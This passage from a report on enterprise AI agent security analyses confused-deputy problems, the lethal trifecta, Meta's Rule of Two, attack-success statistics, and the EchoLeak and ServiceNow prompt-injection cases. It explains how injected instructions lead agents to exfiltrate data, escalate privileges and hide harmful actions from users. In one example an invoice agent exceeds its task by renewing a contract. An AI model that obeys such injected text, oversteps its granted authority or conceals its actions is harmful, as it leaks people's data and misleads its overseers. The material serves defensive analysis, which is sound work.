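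The directory also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output overwrote the bills.

The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler's request to the operating system did not indicate which authority applied. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

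The compiler's permission over the company directory is an example of ambient authority, meaning privileges that a program can use for whatever request it is handling. Tymshare intended the permission for the statistics file, but it also covered any other file in the directory that a customer named.

Hardy considered and rejected several obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reasons to do that. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each change either opened a new security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy preferred to replace file names with "capabilities", objects that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A customer could then pass the compiler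 a capability for their own file but not for the billing file, because they would never have had one.

### Valid credentials, wrong instructions

The office assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Its credentials for the mailbox and the ledger are available at every step, whatever text is in the context. If a hidden line in a delivery notice leads the model to forward the mailbox, the mail server receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that a stranger's words prompted the call.

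*Silent Egress*, a 2026 paper on data theft through web pages, contrasts agents with Hardy's compiler, where the doubt was about whose authority a request should use. It argues that with an agent, the doubt is about what the user intended, because a page's text can pass for the user's instructions. This makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could assign a separate authority to each. An agent has no such lines, because the model chooses the tool and its arguments from everything in the context.

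*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user, and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it complies. The company can prevent this by making the agent use the employee's own permissions.

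That change doesn't help with the delivery notice. The employee is allowed to read and forward their own mail, so (user, mailbox) is in R and the case doesn't meet the formal definition. The person without authority is the sender of the notice, and no permission check covers the sender. An agent can therefore be a confused deputy by letting an employee use the company's authority or by letting an outsider use the employee's.

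In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none automatically checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is authorised. For example, if an agent can change the account that receives a shop's takings, the software may confirm that the new account number has the right format, but not that the account belongs to the shop. Developers can add that check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic tested no live services, so the audit doesn't show how many working agents lack it.

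The system that receives the call usually has even less information. Under the Model Context Protocol, the connector holds the credentials, so a database or payment service authenticates the connector. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service can't identify the agent behind the call or the reason for it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows how several valid permissions can together allow an action nobody approved. In its example, an invoice agent finds that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the renewal is a new contract, and the company only asked the agent to process invoices.

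### The lethal trifecta

A support agent might have three connectors. One reads tickets from customers, another looks up customer records, and the third sends email. A security team that reviews them separately could reasonably approve all three. The ticket connector only reads text that customers chose to write. The records connector returns results only to the agent. The email connector has no access to the records, and the company wants the agent to reply to people.

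Together, the connectors form a path from an outsider to the records and back to an outsider:

1. Someone submits a ticket containing a hidden instruction.
2. The agent reads the ticket, and the model follows the instruction.
3. The agent looks up other customers' records.
4. The agent emails the records to the person who wrote the ticket.

Each connector works as its maker designed it to. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, calls them compositional. The individual operations can all be legitimate, and the harm depends on their order, their arguments and who authorised them.

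*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gave this combination its best-known name. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending them private data.

External communication includes more than email. Any tool that requests a web page or loads an image can also send data to an attacker, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. A link that the agent shows to the user can send data the same way if the user clicks on it.

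Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could be sent out. But people who combine tools from several makers can't rely on such fixes, since no vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison objects to MCP because it encourages people to mix tools in this way.

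### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) adapted the trifecta into a design rule. Under the rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session. Each new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

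| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrusted content | [A] Untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | [B] Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | [C] Communicate externally or change state |
| Main harm | Data theft | Data theft and unwanted actions |
| Advice | Never combine all three | No more than two per session without supervision |

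"Change state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database entry or a bank balance. The trifecta omits this. If the support agent can't send email but can edit customer records, a ticket might still get it to delete a customer's account, even though no data leaves the company. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's version for including other kinds of damage.

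Willison then objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

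Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive. A reviewer may leave a company's public forum out of [B] because it contains no secrets, but an agent that posts there in the company's name could still publish a fraudulent payment notice.

Both frameworks also fail to cover an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The request comes from a trusted person, and the answer stays inside the company. Neither framework includes the relevant test, which is whether this particular employee is allowed to see the data.

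Customer-facing agents are easy to misclassify. A customer who types to a support agent supplies untrusted text and also reads the reply, so the chat itself can carry data out. A designer who counts only email and web requests as external communication will miss this and conclude that the agent has two of the three properties when it has all of them. One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that searches the web and can use its user's private information, with human confirmation for bookings. Meta classes it as [AB], which is reasonable as long as the assistant can reach only the data of the customer it is talking to. If its credential opened every customer's account, its ordinary replies could disclose other people's data.

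Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. It doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, or misleading answers. Meta also notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Counting the paths

The trifecta and the Rule of Two treat each property as present or absent. Both therefore put an agent with one untrusted input in the same category as an agent with ten, though the second gives an attacker many more ways to attack.

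If an agent has u inputs that outsiders can write to, d private data stores and e exits, it has u × d × e paths, because a path needs one of each. The support agent has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 path.

Suppose the company expands the agent's job. The agent now reads tickets, email, web pages and suppliers' documents. It can search customer records, staff mailboxes, contracts, the ledger and source code, and it can send data out by email, web request or a chat channel shared with partners. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 paths from an input, through a data source, to an outbound channel. If each connector has only one role and the security team reviews each separately, the team has carried out 12 reviews and may not have examined any of the 60 paths. A fifth input, such as a feed of product reviews, adds another 1 × 5 × 3 = 15 paths, though the person approving it sees only one more read-only connector.

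The formula gives zero paths if any of the three numbers is zero, so it helps to remove one property completely. Closing only two of the three exits still leaves 20 paths.

This count shows how many paths an attack could take, but not how likely an attack is. An attacker can submit a ticket much more easily than they can edit a supplier's document, and the model will refuse many injected instructions. The 60 paths also aren't independent. The 15 that begin with a ticket all fail if the model ignores the text in the ticket, but if it follows the text, the attacker may be able to choose among them. Extra inputs therefore mostly increase the chance that an attack starts, while extra stores and exits increase what an attacker can do.

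An agent connected to customer records and email can send any record it can read to any address it can email. A billing program that emails customers their invoices connects the same two systems, but its developer has written the one route that data can take, and a reviewer can check it in the code. OpenAI similarly says that conventional software stops when a case falls outside its rules, whereas an agent may infer that another action would help with the task. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review each of an agent's abilities "alone and in combination".

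### Evidence from public connectors

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP connectors for the trifecta's three abilities. A language model first flagged tools based on their descriptions, and the researchers then ran the flagged tools to check what they could do. They confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools from 370 connectors.

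Only two connectors had all three abilities, so a review of one connector at a time would have found just two complete paths. But 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Choosing one connector for each role gives 128 × 155 × 96, or about 1.9 million, possible combinations. Nobody installs all of these connectors, and an attacker can use only those a particular victim has. Still, inspecting connectors individually reveals little about the risk of combining them. The researchers probably missed some risky tools, because about 30% of the connectors needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

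The researchers also built ten working combinations from popular tools. Nine used randomly matched tools from different connectors, and one used three tools from the same connector. In each test, a user asked Cursor, a coding application, to open a page or email containing an instruction the researchers had planted. Cursor ran without asking for approval. Private data reached the destination the researchers had chosen at least once for nine of the ten combinations, and in 36 of the 100 runs.

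Individual combinations leaked between zero and eight times in ten runs. The one that never leaked joined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool for cataloguing a music collection. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together. Leaks also varied widely by model. Of seven named models tested on one combination, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most runs. The attacks used three fixed wordings, so these results don't show whether the two resistant models would withstand an attacker who adapted the text.

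### How separate systems become connected

An agent may be able to access more than its list of tools suggests. In an analysis of privileged execution environments, the machines on which agents run with access to valuable systems, Goel distinguishes between two sources of excess authority. An agent may have tools it doesn't need for its task, or it may need its tools but run them on a machine whose stored credentials they can use. For example, if the coding agent's machine holds the key to the company's cloud storage, the agent can open that storage through its shell, even though its list of tools includes no storage connector.

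Goel tested a simple agent running on GPT-5.1 in four scenarios, with ten runs of each. In one, the agent's commands could read secrets stored in the machine's settings. In another, the agent started an automated pipeline whose script sent secrets out. Secrets leaked in all ten runs of both. After Goel removed the secrets from the machine's settings, the first scenario produced no leaks. Filtering injected instructions out of files worked less well, reducing leaks in a different scenario from nine runs in ten to five. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, and with only ten runs, zero leaks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the same model would leak secrets much less often than it did before they were removed from the settings.

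An agent that uses a shared account can bypass the limits on each person's access, as when a company-wide agent fetches private source code for employees who aren't allowed to see it. Connectors can create the same problem. Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 MCP connectors and found that 2,846, or 46.4%, either had no authorisation checks or reused an earlier authorisation without confirming who was calling. Once one person has logged in, another program that can reach the connector may be able to use that login.

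An attacker would first have to reach the connector, which is difficult if it runs only on its owner's laptop. The 46.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how many connectors a stranger could break into. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let attackers run commands remotely.

A delegated token deals with the salary request by limiting the agent to one employee's permissions. But the agent may still connect systems that used to have a person between them. Before the company installed the agent, a supplier's email could affect the ledger only if an employee read it and decided to make an entry. Now the email can lead to an entry without that decision, and the ledger may record the entry under the employee's name.

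MCP connectors also add untrusted text of their own, because the model reads each connector's description of its tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious tool's description could make an agent read private files and pass their contents to the tool. The malicious connector doesn't need its own access to files or email, because the model can use other connectors that have it. A connector's maker can also change the description after the user approves it. Every outside connector may therefore add one to u, even if it only converts currencies.

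Stored memory can carry untrusted text from one session to another, because many agents save notes about their work and read them back later. Suppose the support agent reads a malicious ticket on Monday, in a session with no access to customer records, and saves a note based on the ticket. On Tuesday, a new session reads the note and has access to both records and email. Tuesday's session started with an empty context, so a designer might count only [B] and [C] under the Rule of Two, but the note contains untrusted text from Monday. If several employees share the same memory, the text can also reach people who never dealt with the ticket. OpenAI includes this among the failures that companies should test for.

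### Trust passed between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, usually with a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, that assigns parts of each job to sub-agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents carry out the orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. The orchestrator can also trust its sub-agents. If an attacker misleads a sub-agent with few privileges, its report may contain instructions that the orchestrator then follows. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the agents, because the misled sub-agent passes the instructions on as part of its normal work.

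Ordinary programs mostly exchange messages with fixed fields, such as an order number and a quantity. Agents exchange free text, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how they often treat one another's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals. One agent might run a script because another reported that it was safe to run. Some systems identify the sender only by a name in the message, which a misled agent can change.

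In tests described in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), a request from another agent was enough to make every model carry out a harmful command, without prompt injection. Those models are now old, and the agents had direct access to a command line, so the result is a poor guide to how often current products would do the same. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied how much the agents trusted each other. More trust led to more risk across 1,488 chains of interaction in which one agent sought help from another that held sensitive information.

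This makes it harder to break up the trifecta by dividing an agent's job. Suppose the company replaces its support agent with three agents that separately read tickets, look up records and send email. Each has at most one of Willison's three properties. But if the ticket agent can pass free text to the records agent, and the records agent can pass its results to the email agent, there is still a path from an outsider's ticket to the records and back out by email. Dividing the work removes that path only if other software restricts what the agents can send one another, for example by letting the ticket agent pass on only a ticket number and a category from a fixed list.

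## How often do injected instructions succeed?

An attacker can get from a support ticket to the customer records only if the model follows the injected instruction. How often that happens depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never worked when the agent was writing code in a restricted environment. When the agent was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time.

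These figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. They are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see and how many times the attacker could retry.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan held a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

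In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which tool call they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools.

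The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent carried out the harmful action, and a language model then checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. The organisers required secrecy because people tend to read an agent's reply rather than its long log of tool calls.

This requirement makes the success rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the check on its reply in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that check only 23.7% of the time and had an overall rate of 0.5%, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant for an attacker who doesn't mind if the user finds out afterwards, as may be true of someone stealing a customer list.

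Every model followed injected instructions in some attacks. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios counted in the published results (which exclude four from a trial round), but Opus 4.5 in only 13. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The company that trained a model seemed to matter more than its capability.

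Results also differed by the kind of work:

| Setting | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email, shopping and finance | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The averages don't show some large differences between models. Injected instructions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use (1.1% compared with 0.6%), but every other model tested in both settings was most vulnerable in tool use.

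The low figure for coding may partly reflect how the organisers built the test, so it may not mean that coding agents are safer. The organisers based the coding scenarios on transcripts of real coding agents, whereas in many of the tool-use scenarios a language model invented the tools' output. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic transcripts looked more like the models' safety training.

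### What the Arena's rates leave out

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Real attackers can rarely see the user's conversation or know which tools the agent has. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. Ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning, the step-by-step working a model can write before it answers. In a later test of known attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning may help a little.

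But the rates also average over all contestants, including beginners. Contestants could test an attack and revise it based on the response before submitting it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, 12.8% of which succeeded, but the published rates also count unsubmitted attempts as failures. Effort was uneven because contestants chose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to what the best contestants could do, and the published rates are not a reliable upper bound for a skilled attacker who knows as much as the contestants did.

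Successful attacks were often reusable. The researchers selected 2,679 of them and ran each on the other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could improve the odds of success by developing attacks against the most resistant one.

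### Newer models

The Arena's 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has held further rounds since, and AI companies now test new models on attacks collected in those rounds. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

The 2.0% given earlier for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the share of injections that succeeded within 15 attempts. Its rate for a single attempt was 0.2%. Schneier on Security quotes Anthropic's figures for other companies' models on the same test. The best of them, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%.

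OpenAI has improved its models' resistance to injected instructions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks from the Arena's rounds in early 2026. Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for Sol, so the two companies' tests must have differed somewhat, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. The gap is large enough that Opus 5 was probably more resistant, but not necessarily four times as resistant.

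Astra's 8.5% also measures something different from the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original competition, which is the share of all individual attempts that succeeded, including clumsy ones. Astra's figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts with a curated set of attacks.

On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. Failures fell about 18-fold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. A likely reason for the gap is that the internal test uses GPT-Red, as OpenAI's training does, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. The two measures also count attempts differently, but that explains little of the gap. In another OpenAI test, agents found a message board with planted instructions, for example to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI had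 repeatedly revised this test to draw out the behaviour.

A new model isn't always better at everything. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on safety tests for coding and computer use it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Even the figures for Opus 5 and Astra describe models that are a few months old, and newer ones have come out since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for their successors in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November.

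Google's models have also improved, though from a weaker starting point. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for a different test, listed attack success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, Google's system card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, so buyers are left to rely on outside tests like these.

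Even for a single model, the attack success rate can vary more than tenfold between tests. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the Arena. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan test. As a browser agent facing an attacker that adapted its text, the model had a rate of 8.0%, which fell to 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. A company comparing products should therefore look for results from the same test, with the same safeguards and number of attempts.

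### What happens when attackers try again

Because a model has only learned to favour some sources over others, its success rate against attacks doesn't fall to zero, and even a low rate can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 8.5%, an attacker reaches 63% after about 11 attempts.

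Published figures for repeated attempts show that real attempts aren't independent. The table compares those figures with what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
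| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured figure is lower every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, mostly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones, so the next 50 attempts will succeed less often than average.

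The Arena results illustrate how much this matters. Suppose contestants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios, and that the 13 in which they succeeded were all equally easy. The success rate would be about 1.4% per attempt in those 13 and zero in the rest. After 200 attempts, an attacker would have a 94% chance of success in each of the 13, which averages 33% across all 37 scenarios. The formula gives 63% when applied to the average rate. Whenever success rates vary between scenarios, the formula overestimates the average chance of success after several attempts in this way.

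The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, while an attacker who sees what failed can write something better. At the 0.67% success rate of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 26% of the time. Their automated attacker, which revised its emails as it went, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios with at most 45 attempts.

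Attackers can also pay for access to a commercial model, build a similar agent and practise on it without the target noticing. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model in the same scenario, at least half of them worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attacker has found a working email and can guess roughly what the victim's agent will be doing, that email's chance of success may be far closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

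So 63% is too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar text to one agent, and too low for one who can watch the results and adapt. Defenders also can't reliably tell how many attempts an attacker has made from the number they can observe.

Successes also tend to be correlated across companies whose agents run on the same model. If an attacker sends the same email to 200 such companies, a 0.5% success rate means one success on average, but most such emails will work nowhere and a few will work at many companies at once.

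### Fixed tests flatter defences

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

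Google DeepMind got similar results when it tested several defences for Gemini. They greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones, SecurityBrief reports. Training the model itself helped more. In an email scenario, the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google's researchers called Gemini 2.5 their most secure model family to date, which compares it only with Google's earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Arena.

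The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have some of the same weakness. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people devised against earlier models, without adapting them to the new one. Gray Swan also gives each company the attacks that worked on its models, to help make them more robust. A later model may therefore resist these attacks partly because its developer trained it on similar ones. New competitions reduce this problem because contestants attack the current models directly, so Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold one every quarter.

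### Attacks by criminals

All of these rates come from tests, and there is much less evidence about attacks by criminals. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into what AI agents read. This is evidence of intent and some investment, but it doesn't establish how many attacks criminals have launched or how many worked. Researchers have demonstrated many injections against products on the market, but these demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible.

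The small number of known cases is weak evidence that few have happened. In the Arena, contestants thousands of times got an agent to do something harmful and then give its user an ordinary-looking reply. If an agent stole a company's data this way, the systems it called would record valid requests with valid credentials. The company might learn of the theft only when the data turned up elsewhere, and might never trace it to an email the agent had read.

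To estimate how many attacks succeed in practice, you would need to know how often agents encounter them. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages from outsiders each day, one in 100,000 contains a competent attack, and 0.5% of those attacks work. That agent would be compromised about once every 55 years, but across 10,000 such agents, an attack would succeed every two days. If attacks were 100 times as common, 50 would succeed each day. The 0.5% comes from the Arena, but the one in 100,000 is invented. The real frequency can't be estimated from the Arena because every email in that competition is an attack.

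## What has gone wrong with enterprise agents?

The best-documented failures of enterprise agents are demonstrations by security researchers, not attacks on real companies. The researchers usually report a weakness privately and publish it once it is fixed. Published accounts of EchoLeak and ReLeak (two sets of flaws in Microsoft's office assistant) and of a test of ServiceNow's agents are detailed enough to trace whose text the agent read and whose authority it used.

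### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams, Word and other Office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's Microsoft systems and adds what it finds to the model's context. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Ravia heads the research team, then part of Aim Security, that found EchoLeak.

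Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but its searches can retrieve emails sent by anyone. In the demonstration, an outsider's email contained an instruction for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search retrieved this email along with internal documents. The model followed the instruction and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the researchers' server.

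Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads its search to the email. Ravia's team wrote the email to match questions on various topics, but didn't report how often Copilot retrieved it.

*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes an attacker who had no account at the company. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, which made it a confused deputy for the attacker.

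An attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and the documents it had retrieved, though not everything the employee could open. But the attacker didn't need to know what the company's files contained, because the model could pick out the most sensitive details.

Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed an email that read like ordinary correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in some formats. A browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere, and the attack sent the data out through that service. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the researchers got it to leave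 out the email.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June, as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Under both ratings, an attacker could easily steal confidential data without an account. Only Microsoft's rating also included effects on systems beyond the vulnerable component and some changes to data.

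There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's statement carries some weight because it runs the service and can examine records that its customers can't. But such an attack would leave few obvious signs, since the victim would see at most what looked like a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use.

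Microsoft also offers settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails or opening emails with certain sensitivity labels, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. Blocking external emails would remove the route that EchoLeak used, but it would also stop Copilot from comparing two suppliers' emailed offers, which is the sort of work companies buy it to do.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist

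ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage internal requests, such as asking the IT department to repair a laptop. Its AI agents are part of a product called Now Assist. According to SecurityBrief, about 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow, though that figure covers all its software, not just the agents.

An agent in Now Assist can call on other agents when it can't finish a task alone. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an experiment by its researcher Aaron Costello showing how an attacker could exploit this. Three default settings made the attack possible: both language models that customers could choose supported the feature, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was visible to its teammates.

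Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads IT tickets and categorises them. The other can read, create and change records in a large group of database tables, including the tickets. Costello also created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but not read other people's, and used it to put an instruction in a ticket's description.

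When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and recruited the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

In Costello's test, both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, because Now Assist agents use the authority of whoever starts the interaction unless a company configures them otherwise. The agents differed in their tools. The person who wrote the ticket had few privileges and gained the use of the administrator's access. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

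The stolen text never left ServiceNow. Neither agent needed to send an email or request a web page, so a reviewer looking for the lethal trifecta might have found no way for data to get out. An agent only needed to edit a ticket that the attacker could read. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. With outgoing email enabled, the agents could also send records out of the company.

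AppOmni describes no attack on a real company. An attacker would need to write a ticket, or another field that an agent reads, and someone with more privileges would then have to have an agent process it. An employee or an outsider with a stolen login could easily write such a ticket. The attack also worked only when the agents' tools could run without anyone approving each use.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025), but found the behaviour alarming because the default settings produced it.

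The agents used only features that the settings allowed, and administrators could change those settings. But AppOmni found that users often didn't realise their agents had joined a team. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer at once, while a clearer manual protects only the ServiceNow customers who read it and then change their settings. AppOmni advises requiring approval before agents change records or send email, and grouping agents into small teams that contain only those needed for one task.

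AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the problem. On 19 November 2025, it launched a product to detect and block such attacks on ServiceNow (AppOmni, 2025). This interest might affect how alarming its description is, but AppOmni isn't the only source for the finding, since ServiceNow confirmed how the agents behave.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. The team had moved to Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025.

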